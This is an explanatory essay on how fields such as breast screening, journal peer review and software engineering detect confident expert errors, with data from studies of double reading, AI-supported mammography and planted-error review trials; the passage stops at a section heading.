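# How professions catch confident errors by experts, and which of their methods work on AI

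## Why confident expert errors are hard to catch

People often act on specialist work that they could not redo themselves. A surgeon operates based on a radiologist's reading, and a jury weighs a fingerprint match that no juror could have made. The work is usually sound, but when part of it is wrong, that part tends to look like the rest, because the same trained person produced it in the same format and with the same confidence. A fluent error is a mistake whose wording, form and confidence give no sign that it is wrong. Several professions have developed procedures for catching fluent errors, which are newly relevant now that AI systems produce a growing share of expert work.

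A multiplication error got through peer review in a 2024 study of black plastic household goods, published in the journal *Chemosphere*. Three researchers, two of them at the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future, reported finding flame retardants in kitchen utensils, toys and other items. They estimated that a person cooking with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one of these chemicals, decaBDE. The US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, or 420,000 nanograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult. The researchers put it at 42,000, as Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* recounts, which made the estimated intake look close to the reference dose.

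Joe Schwarcz, who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, found the error after publication, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Your black plastic kitchen utensils aren’t so toxic after all* (2024). In *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) then replaced their statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose, saying instead that it was an order of magnitude lower. They maintained that the error did not affect the paper's overall conclusion.

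Anyone could have done that multiplication, but nothing on the page marked 42,000 as suspect. Machine-written work fails in the same way. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the 722 mathematics manuscripts, which were written by an AI model. Most expert mistakes are harder to check than arithmetic. A reader needs a laboratory to repeat a measurement and a radiologist's training to reread a mammogram. Readers therefore have to decide how far to rely on work they can test only in part.

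In AI safety research, "scalable oversight" refers to methods people use to supervise an AI system that has more expertise than they do. In a short blog post, *Supervising unreliable experts*, yondonfu observes that organisations have long managed to supervise human staff who know more than their supervisors, using methods such as peer review and red teaming, in which colleagues deliberately attack a piece of work to find its faults.

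### Testing the work and judging the expert

A content check is a test of the work itself, such as repeating a calculation, reading a cited source or looking at an image again. A personal signal is evidence about an expert's reliability that comes from their manner, reputation, motive or liability for mistakes. Schwarcz ran a content check. A reader who trusted the plastics paper because scientists had written it, or distrusted it because some of them worked for a campaigning group, relied on a personal signal. Either reaction might have been reasonable, but neither would have found the missing zero.

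The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* draws a similar distinction between assessing a disputed issue for oneself and assessing the reliability of the people who testify about it. It grants that laypeople are unlikely to settle the issue themselves because training gives experts such an advantage. This is less of an obstacle for institutions than for individuals, since a hospital or a journal can commission a content check from a second specialist even if none of its managers could carry one out. But the managers must then decide how much that specialist's approval is worth, and they face the same difficulty in judging it.

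Personal signals appeal to people largely because they are easy to read, but some are becoming less reliable. Polished prose used to require education and careful editing, so it was an imperfect sign of competence. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) explains this with costly signalling theory, which holds that a signal deserves trust only while it is hard to fake. Language models have made fluent text almost effortless to produce, so readers who still assume it takes effort will trust text that doesn't deserve it.

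### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The best-known account of how a layperson can judge experts comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001). Goldman imagines a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other and has no opinions about their field that could settle the matter. He disagrees with the philosopher John Hardwig that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to believe that the expert's reasons are good. He lists five sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement by other experts, appraisals of the experts by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

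A novice can test some of an expert's argument, though often not much. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if the novice can establish its truth and esoteric if the novice cannot. Testing an exoteric statement is a content check, and the reference dose for a 60-kilogram adult was an exoteric statement in a largely esoteric paper. When the premises are esoteric, the novice can still follow the debate. If one expert answers every point and the rival never offers a rebuttal, Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. He is warier of speed and smoothness, which are personal signals, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can acquire a "stylistic polish" that does not reflect expertise.

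Appraisals and credentials are also personal signals. Goldman argues that they are an indirect form of agreement, because the body that awards a degree certifies that the candidate has mastered the methods and accepts the basic facts that the certifiers accept. A credential therefore offers little protection against a mistake that the whole field makes.

Interests and biases are also personal signals, and are often among the easier ones to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A gap that large justifies caution about company-funded reports as a group, but we cannot tell from it which ones are faulty. The gap also would not have appeared if every sponsor had shared the same bias.

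Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about experts. Novices can use them because some statements that only experts can assess at first can be checked by anyone later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things before others can tell has shown some special competence, even to people who don't understand how it works. Each entry in a track record is a later check of what the expert said, which a confident manner does not provide, and such a record can be compiled for a machine as well as for a person. But novices cannot always consult one. Goldman concedes that jurors, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the past performance of rival witnesses.

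Agreement by other experts is harder to classify because its value depends on what they did before agreeing. A colleague's agreement gives the novice a content check if the colleague repeated the analysis, but it only passes on a personal signal if the colleague deferred to a famous name.

Goldman's verdict on the novice's prospects is mixed, and *No Trespassing!* rejects his approach. Fluent errors pose a further difficulty. Goldman's novice knows that something is in dispute because two experts disagree, but readers of the plastics paper saw a single team's figure with no visible rival, so they had no particular reason to look for an error.

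### What a second judge adds

Institutions usually check an expert's judgment by asking another expert. Goldman shows that the second expert's agreement adds support only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If an expert endorses 80% of the true claims put to her and 20% of the false ones, her endorsement raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 80%. Endorsement by an equally reliable expert who reached the view independently raises it to about 94%. But if the second expert simply believes whatever the first one does, the probability stays at 80%, however many such followers agree. Someone who agrees with the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same for true and false claims.

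The same point applies to errors that slip past two checkers. Suppose that two judges each miss a share *m* of errors, and that *r* is the correlation between their misses: 0 if one judge's miss makes the other's no more likely, 1 if they always miss the same things. The share that both miss is then

m² + r·m(1 − m).

This formula assumes that the judges have equal miss rates. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the general version to AI systems that audit other AI systems. The first term is the rate of joint misses if errors were independent. The second is the extra joint misses that correlation adds, since m(1 − m) is the variance of an event that happens with probability *m*. For judges who each miss 20% of errors, the formula gives the following results.

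| Correlation of misses (r) | Errors that both judges miss | Share of the first judge's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If two judges' misses have a correlation of 0.5, a second judge who finds 80% of errors overall finds only 40% of those the first judge missed, which are the ones that matter to the institution. Testing the second judge alone would not reveal this.

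Separate work does not guarantee independent errors. Designers of critical systems had proposed running several separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, then ran every program on the same million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet some test cases made eight programs fail at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, the chance of finding any such case in the million would have been only about 1 in 5,000 if the failures were independent.

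Knight and Leveson had suspected this beforehand, because some parts of a problem are harder than others and people tend to make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the students gave very similar answers.

The experiment is also relevant to blinding, which means keeping a checker from knowing the first expert's conclusion, or keeping an expert from knowing that a case is a test. The first kind of blinding stops the checker from copying, which removes one cause of correlated misses. It doesn't help when a case is hard for everybody, or when two checkers learned the same habits from the same training. Shared training is a real concern with AI models too, and researchers have begun to measure the errors that models share.

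### What passing a check proves

A check's detection rate is the share of real errors it finds, and its false alarm rate is how often it reports an error where there is none. Frequent false alarms waste effort and may lead people to ignore the check. How far a reader should trust work that has passed depends on both rates and on how common errors were before the check.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 papers submitted to a journal are flawed, and that a reviewer stops 30% of the flawed papers and none of the sound ones. (Experimenters have measured real reviewers' detection rates by planting known errors in manuscripts.) The reviewer rejects 30 papers and passes 970, of which 70 are flawed. Review has lowered the share of flawed papers from 10% to about 7.2%, which is a real gain, but most readers would expect far fewer flaws in papers described as "peer-reviewed". With a detection rate of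 90%, the share would drop to about 1.1%. False alarms reduce the benefit. If the reviewer also stopped 30% of the sound papers, exactly 10% of the papers that passed would be flawed, the same share as before review. Such a reviewer resembles Goldman's follower, who agrees equally often with truths and mistakes.

Finding one error also does not show that the rest of a paper is correct. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) published a second *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*, reporting that they had also misinterpreted the formula behind their intake estimate. The correct figure was 7,900 nanograms a day, but their first correction had repeated the old figure of 34,700 while fixing the reference dose beside it. As a share of the reference dose, the estimated intake fell from 83% to 8% after the first correction and to less than 2% after the second. They again held that their core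 findings stood, because the study's purpose was to establish whether the chemicals were present, not whether the exposure was acceptable.

An expert's confidence could help a reader decide where to look for errors if it were well calibrated. When a well-calibrated expert makes claims with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct. A reader cannot judge calibration from a single claim. Knight and Leveson asked their programmers to estimate the reliability of their own programs, and the 21 who answered gave figures from 0.75 to 1.0, with a median of 0.95. Every program succeeded on more than 99% of the tests, so most of these programmers had underestimated their programs. Experts can evidently be underconfident as well as overconfident, and nobody would have known which these programmers were without the million tests.

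### Six professions with measured checks

Mammography, journal publishing, mathematics, intelligence analysis, fingerprint examination and the courts all have to act on confident work by skilled people. They are useful to compare because each relies on a different check and researchers have measured how those checks perform. In breast screening, a second reader examines the same images. Journals send manuscripts to outside reviewers, and mathematicians can now supplement human referees with a computer that verifies every step of a proof. Intelligence agencies review an analyst's sources and can score forecasts once the outcomes are known, which is a systematic version of Goldman's track record. Fingerprint laboratories can have a second examiner repeat a comparison without knowing the first result, or slip test cases into ordinary casework. Courts rely for much of the checking on cross-examination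 by the opposing lawyer, who has a strong incentive to find faults but seldom has the training to repeat the expert's work.

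## Second readings of mammograms, by radiologists and by AI

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are small. The person who reads the images, usually a radiologist, decides only whether a woman needs further tests. Readers find cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred, so nearly every decision is an all-clear, and nearly every all-clear is right. A mistaken all-clear is a fluent error that is hard to spot, because it has almost no wording to examine and is recorded in the same way as the correct ones. European programmes therefore rely on double reading, in which two readers examine the same mammogram.

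### From the first reading to the missed cancers

England invites women between 50 and 70 for breast screening every three years. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes how its screening centres handle the images. A first reader examines them and either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. A second reader then examines the same images and also decides whether to clear or recall her. Both must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel decides. Of the 46 centres in the trial that supplied the paper's data, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group that had to reach a consensus. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, to limit the number of recalls.

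A recalled woman has further imaging and, if doctors still suspect cancer, a biopsy, so false alarms are discovered soon after the reading. Missed cancers take longer to discover, because a woman whose cancer both readers overlooked usually learns of it when she notices symptoms. If this happens before her next screening appointment, the programme records an interval cancer. Researchers can then calculate sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, so a specificity of 97% means a false alarm rate of 3%.

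In Cooper and colleagues' data, 11,860 women had a cancer that screening found or that appeared within three years. Screening had cleared 2,070 of them, about 17%. Not all of these interval cancers resulted from reading mistakes, because some tumours become visible only after the appointment. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Counting interval cancers therefore overstates the readers' errors, but the count gives screening a track record of the kind Goldman recommends.

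### What the second reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) measures the second reader's contribution using a year of routine records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The records come from CO-OPS, a trial that tested whether readers tire as they work through a batch of mammograms, and show how many women would have been recalled at each stage.

| Who decides | Women recalled | Share of women screened |
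|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Either reader | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Two readers, then arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

The centres found 7,055 cancers, and only the second reader had spotted 627 (8.9%) of them. Double reading with arbitration found more cancers than a first reader alone and recalled fewer women.

A check that catches more errors usually raises more false alarms too, and the second readers did raise more, adding 11,562 women to the first readers' recalls. But the arbitrators then cleared 16,994 women, including many whom only the first reader had wanted to recall. They could do this without missing many cancers because most disputed cases involve healthy women. Disagreement also picks out a small group of doubtful images, which the arbitrators can examine far more closely than anyone could examine all 805,206. As a result, the centres found one cancer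 for every 4.7 women recalled, compared with about one for every six if they had relied on first readers alone.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening examinations in a Dutch region that recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, without arbitration. The second reader found 82 cancers in addition to the 616 that the first had found, a gain of 13%, but also added 530 false alarms. The recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6%.

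Neither study observed readers who were really working alone. In England, arbitrators may have dismissed a few cancers that the first reader had flagged, which would put the true gain somewhat below 627. Coolen and colleagues add that radiologists might read differently if they knew that no colleague would check the mammograms after them.

The Dutch figures also show how far the readers' misses overlapped. The first reader detected 71% of the cancers and missed 250, counting those that surfaced over the next two years. The second reader caught 82 of those 250, or 33%. An equally good second reader whose errors were independent of the first reader's would have caught about 71% of them. Neither reader knew the other's decision, so copying cannot explain the shortfall. Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the images, and others were hard for everybody, like the test cases that several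 of Knight and Leveson's programs failed at once.

It is less clear whether the cancers that only the second reader found matter as much as the rest. In the English records, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct), compared with 22.0% of the others. The invasive cancers among them were smaller than the other invasive cancers, with a mean size of 14.2 mm rather than 16.7 mm. They had spread to fewer lymph nodes and tended to be of lower grade, meaning their cells looked less abnormal.

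Screening exists to find small tumours, which are easier to treat. But some of them would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime, and finding one of these leads to treatment she did not need. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. They cannot tell which women it has happened to, because once surgeons have removed a tumour nobody can learn what it would have done. The CO-OPS researchers themselves described the clinical significance of the extra cancers as a matter of debate, according to Yee, in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*

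Some difference was bound to appear, since a first reader rarely misses a large, obvious tumour. The difference is also only in averages, and about 70% of the extra English cancers were invasive. The extra Dutch cancers were of lower grade too. Coolen and colleagues found no significant difference in size or spread to the lymph nodes, but 82 cases are too few to rule one out. Finding the second reader's 627 cancers therefore probably helps patients less than finding 627 average ones would, but nobody knows how much less.

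### When the second reader can see the first decision

English screening centres differ in whether the second reader knows what the first decided. Their software has a blinding option that replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". Cooper and colleagues used this difference between centres to test whether second readers conform to the first reader's opinion. Their data covered 1,119,191 women, and the second reader worked blind for 34% of them.

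When the first reader had cleared a woman, blinding made no difference. Among women at their first screening, second readers recalled about 2.3% of those cleared, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers who could see this also recalled her 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those who could not. First readers clear about 95% of women, so an all-clear is probably too common to influence second readers, whereas a recall suggests that there is something to find.

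A five-point difference is modest, but it matters because a woman usually goes straight to further tests when both readers find her mammogram suspicious. A second reader who conforms to the first therefore keeps a doubtful case out of arbitration, which eliminates most false alarms. After arbitration, the centres recalled 3.96% of women with blinding and 4.16% without blinding. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer with blinding, compared with 20.6% without. Sensitivity was almost identical, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

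Nobody assigned the centres to blinding at random, so other differences between them could explain some of this. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind (5.09% against 5.35%), although they had no earlier decision to copy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may have read differently because a colleague would see their decision, or that the centres differed. The lower recall rate still appeared in an analysis of six centres that used both methods. The evidence for conformity is stronger than the evidence that blinding improves results for patients.

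The effect of blinding also depends on how a programme handles disagreements. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch comparison by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in which any disagreement led to a recall. In that comparison, blinding raised sensitivity from 75.5% to 83.1% and the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%. In England, by contrast, blinding led to more arbitration.

### How the MASAI trial used AI

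Double reading takes two radiologists' time for every woman screened, though nearly all the women are healthy, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

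In the AI-supported readings described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the marks were hidden at first, and the radiologists were told to switch them on only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

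The AI's score was meant to influence the radiologists. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias" because knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms should lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms there, and knowing that it is common among high-scoring ones should help them miss fewer cancers. This is the opposite of blinded second reading, in which the second radiologist does not know the first one's judgment.

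Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the results for the main outcome, interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with Hernström and colleagues' earlier figures.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
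| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% less reading, found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. They still used their own judgment, recalling only 38.9% of the women the system placed at the very highest risk.

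### What a non-inferiority trial shows

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than that of double reading. Lång and colleagues chose this margin by weighing the number of interval cancers against the reading work that AI might save. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

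The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.2, so AI-supported screening passed. But the interval includes 1, the value for no difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 70 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

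Commentators have not always distinguished these two conclusions. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, also welcomed the trial but noted that the reduction was not statistically significant. A reduction of that size would matter if it were real, but it could easily have arisen by chance.

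The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant. However, screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years (about 82, compared with 93 in the control group, based on the published rates). If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced in that time, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Chance may account for part of the gap. Otherwise, many of the extra cancers were either slow ones that the next round of screening would have found or cases of overdiagnosis. Both would raise the measured sensitivity, but only finding the slow cancers earlier would help the patient.

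The evidence from tumour types is mixed. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, where overdiagnosis is a particular concern, did not increase. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Hernström and colleagues expect later follow-up to be informative. Fewer advanced cancers in the AI group at the next screening round would suggest that AI had found dangerous tumours earlier.

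Careless conduct of a trial can make its groups look more alike, which favours the new method in a non-inferiority trial. This could have had little effect in MASAI, where fewer than 1% of the women received the other group's type of reading. A more serious limitation is that the trial tested one combination of scores, marks, instructions and radiologists, so its result may not apply to a different AI system or to readers who turn on the marks first. The second readers in the control group could see the first reader's decision, as is normal in that part of Sweden, so the trial did not compare AI with blinded double reading.

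### Radiologists who receive wrong suggestions

MASAI measured how well the arrangement worked on average, including when the AI was wrong. Other researchers have studied such cases separately to measure automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists what appeared to be an AI system. For each of 50 mammograms, it suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

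The least experienced radiologists chose the right BI-RADS category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still chose the wrong category more often than not after a wrong suggestion. The experiment didn't compare these results with unaided reading, so the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

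A more recent experiment used a real AI system's mistakes and compared reading with and without its help. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to examine 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later the readers examined the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 normal mammograms. The full study appeared in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026.

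On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from ten cancers found to five or six. The AI had not explicitly labeled these images normal, but the readers seem to have treated the absence of a correct mark as evidence that there was no cancer.

False marks did no such harm. On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The AI's low suspicion scores may have reassured them. In one case in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI put three marks on a normal mammogram but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read unaided, and only two did with the AI.

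The eye-tracking results are only a partial explanation. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes paused on the image 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers missed lesions because they searched less. A 6% drop in pauses seems small when readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found without AI, so some may have looked in the right place and dismissed what they saw. The study was small, and its readers had little experience of working with AI.

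Changes in attention are not always harmful. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. RSNA (2025), the radiology society that publishes *Radiology*, reported that the radiologists' accuracy improved with AI support. Concentrating on the flagged areas helps when the cancer is in one of them.

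### Why the trial and the experiments can both be right

The experiments show what happens when the AI is wrong, while the trial shows the combined effect of its right and wrong suggestions. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%) in Taib and colleagues' test set because the researchers had deliberately collected its failures. Such failures are rarer in ordinary screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies of old mammograms in which the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that screening had found and to 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed.

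A rough calculation shows how AI can cause many errors and still improve the total. Double reading in MASAI's control group found 262 cancers and missed about 93 that appeared later (interval cancers). If the AI had scored 10–13% of the 262 below 10, and those low scores had reduced detection by 45%, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers would have missed 12 to 15 of them. But the AI would also have given about 42 of the 93 interval cancers the top score, and readers would have had a second chance to find them. Finding just over a third of those 42 would make up for the loss. The calculation ignores any cancers missed because one person, not two, read most of the images, and readers may behave differently in a clinic than in a laboratory. But it shows that the trial's result is compatible even with a strong automation bias.

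MASAI's procedure probably also weakened the bias. Radiologists searched the images themselves before they turned on the AI's marks, and a second radiologist read the riskiest cases. The radiologists were also deciding on real patients, few of whom had cancer, whereas two-thirds of the cases in the eye-tracking test were cancers.

Automation bias could still have occurred in the trial, most likely among mammograms with low scores, where a single radiologist knew that the AI had found little to worry about. A cancer missed there would count as one of the AI group's interval cancers, but the overall rate would not show why the radiologist had missed it. The AI group also had fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 in the control group), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI tends to give these tumours low scores, but an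 earlier study did not support this, and the difference could be due to chance.

Radiologists' trust in the AI can also change over time. The gain in detection was larger in the full trial than in the first 80,000 women, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have come to trust the system as they saw its suggestions confirmed. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers who are used to an AI system that performs well may not notice if an update to its software, or to the mammography machine, makes it worse. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. Such tests are needed more as trust grows, because readers become less likely to notice the system's mistakes themselves.

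### AI as an independent second reader

Another way to limit automation bias is to keep the AI's opinion from radiologists until they have recorded their own. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case the AI scored above a set risk level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports the study's estimate that one radiologist plus AI would have found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. This gain is smaller than MASAI's 29%, but the two studies used AI differently, and Hernström and colleagues think different software may also explain part of the gap.

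An independent AI reader cannot bias the first reading, but people still have to decide what to do when it disagrees with the radiologist. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied such decisions using old mammograms from two London centres. They replaced the second reader's original decision with that of a Google AI system. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, some from this AI process and some from the ordinary one with two human readers. They had more than three years of follow-up on 45,602 women, so they knew which of them later developed cancer.

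Arbitration removed most of the AI's apparent advantage in early detection. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and 34.0% of the cancers found at the next screening round, while two human readers had flagged only 15.4% and 12.8%. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 8.1% with the AI, and 5.9% and 5.5% without it. Overall sensitivity and specificity were no more than five percentage points worse with the AI, and Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. Using the AI halves the number of routine readings, but the time saving is smaller, partly because the AI created more disagreements. At one centre, the share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%.

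The arbitrators were usually right to overrule the AI. They cleared 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had recalled. But they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or would later develop it. Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the location of the cancer in 84 of these women. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators saw a box around healthy tissue and had good reason to reject it. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. The arbitrators could often compare the images with a woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse, and an area that had not changed may have looked harmless. The system also gave no reasons for its marks and displayed no confidence scores.

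These arbitrators rejected correct marks, whereas the readers in Taib and colleagues' study were misled by missing ones. Both groups cleared women who had cancer, but making readers generally more sceptical of AI would correct only the mistakes caused by missing marks. Warren and colleagues suggest that centres could send cases straight to recall, without arbitration, when the AI is very confident. This might have spared some of the 93 women a delayed diagnosis, but it would also remove the step at which people catch most of the AI's false alarms. Even among the women whom MASAI's system placed at the highest risk, radiologists judged that most did not need to come back.

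## Journal peer review and planted errors

A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the field, called referees or reviewers, who are normally unpaid and have several weeks to reply. Each writes a report on the paper's faults and recommends publishing, revising or rejecting it, and the editor then decides. Unlike a second radiologist, who examines the same images as the first, a referee usually sees only what the authors wrote about their work.

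Referees seldom rerun an analysis, inspect the raw data or read every cited source, because any of these could take longer than the rest of the review. They trust that the researchers made the measurements they describe and that the cited papers support the claims attached to them. They can still judge whether the methods suit the question and whether the conclusions follow from the results. But they skip some quick checks too. Well-known medical journals have published trial reports whose abstracts give a registration number that does not exist. Anyone could have discovered this by looking up the number in the public registry.

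### The BMJ trial

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, measured what its referees catch by planting errors in papers. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a day-long workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. The reviewers assessed the first paper before any training, the second two to three months after the training and the third about six months later. Not everyone reviewed all three. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper.

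Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to its groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors concerning a study's context.

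These counts may understate what the reviewers saw, because a referee who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to continue. In an earlier *BMJ* test with eight planted errors, none of the 300 reviewers reported more than five. One of them, Trisha Greenhalgh, recalled in *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report. But early stopping cannot explain the whole result of the later trial. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it.

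The setting was also artificial because the reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, which could have made them less careful or more careful. Some found the original articles and then searched harder for planted errors.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found 2.13 major errors on average, while those who had used the self-taught package found 3.14 and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96. On the third paper, the untrained group found 2.71 and the trained groups found 3.37 and 3.18, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores and multiple comparisons.

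Trained reviewers also recommended rejecting the second paper more often (92% and 84%, against 76% without training). Rejection was the right answer, but the higher rates don't show that training improved the reviewers' judgment. Every test paper was full of errors, so a reviewer who had simply become harsher would have scored just as well. Measuring how many false alarms the training caused would have required clean papers.

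Later research has not found a better way to train referees. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of a 2023 review of ten randomised trials, concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of peer review. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist made almost no difference across 421 manuscripts. The review includes only one trial of error detection, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7. Cochrane counts this as a slight improvement, with low certainty. The trial appears to be the *BMJ* one, since the number of reviewers (418) and the untrained group's score match those for the third paper in that trial.

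### Better papers and several reports

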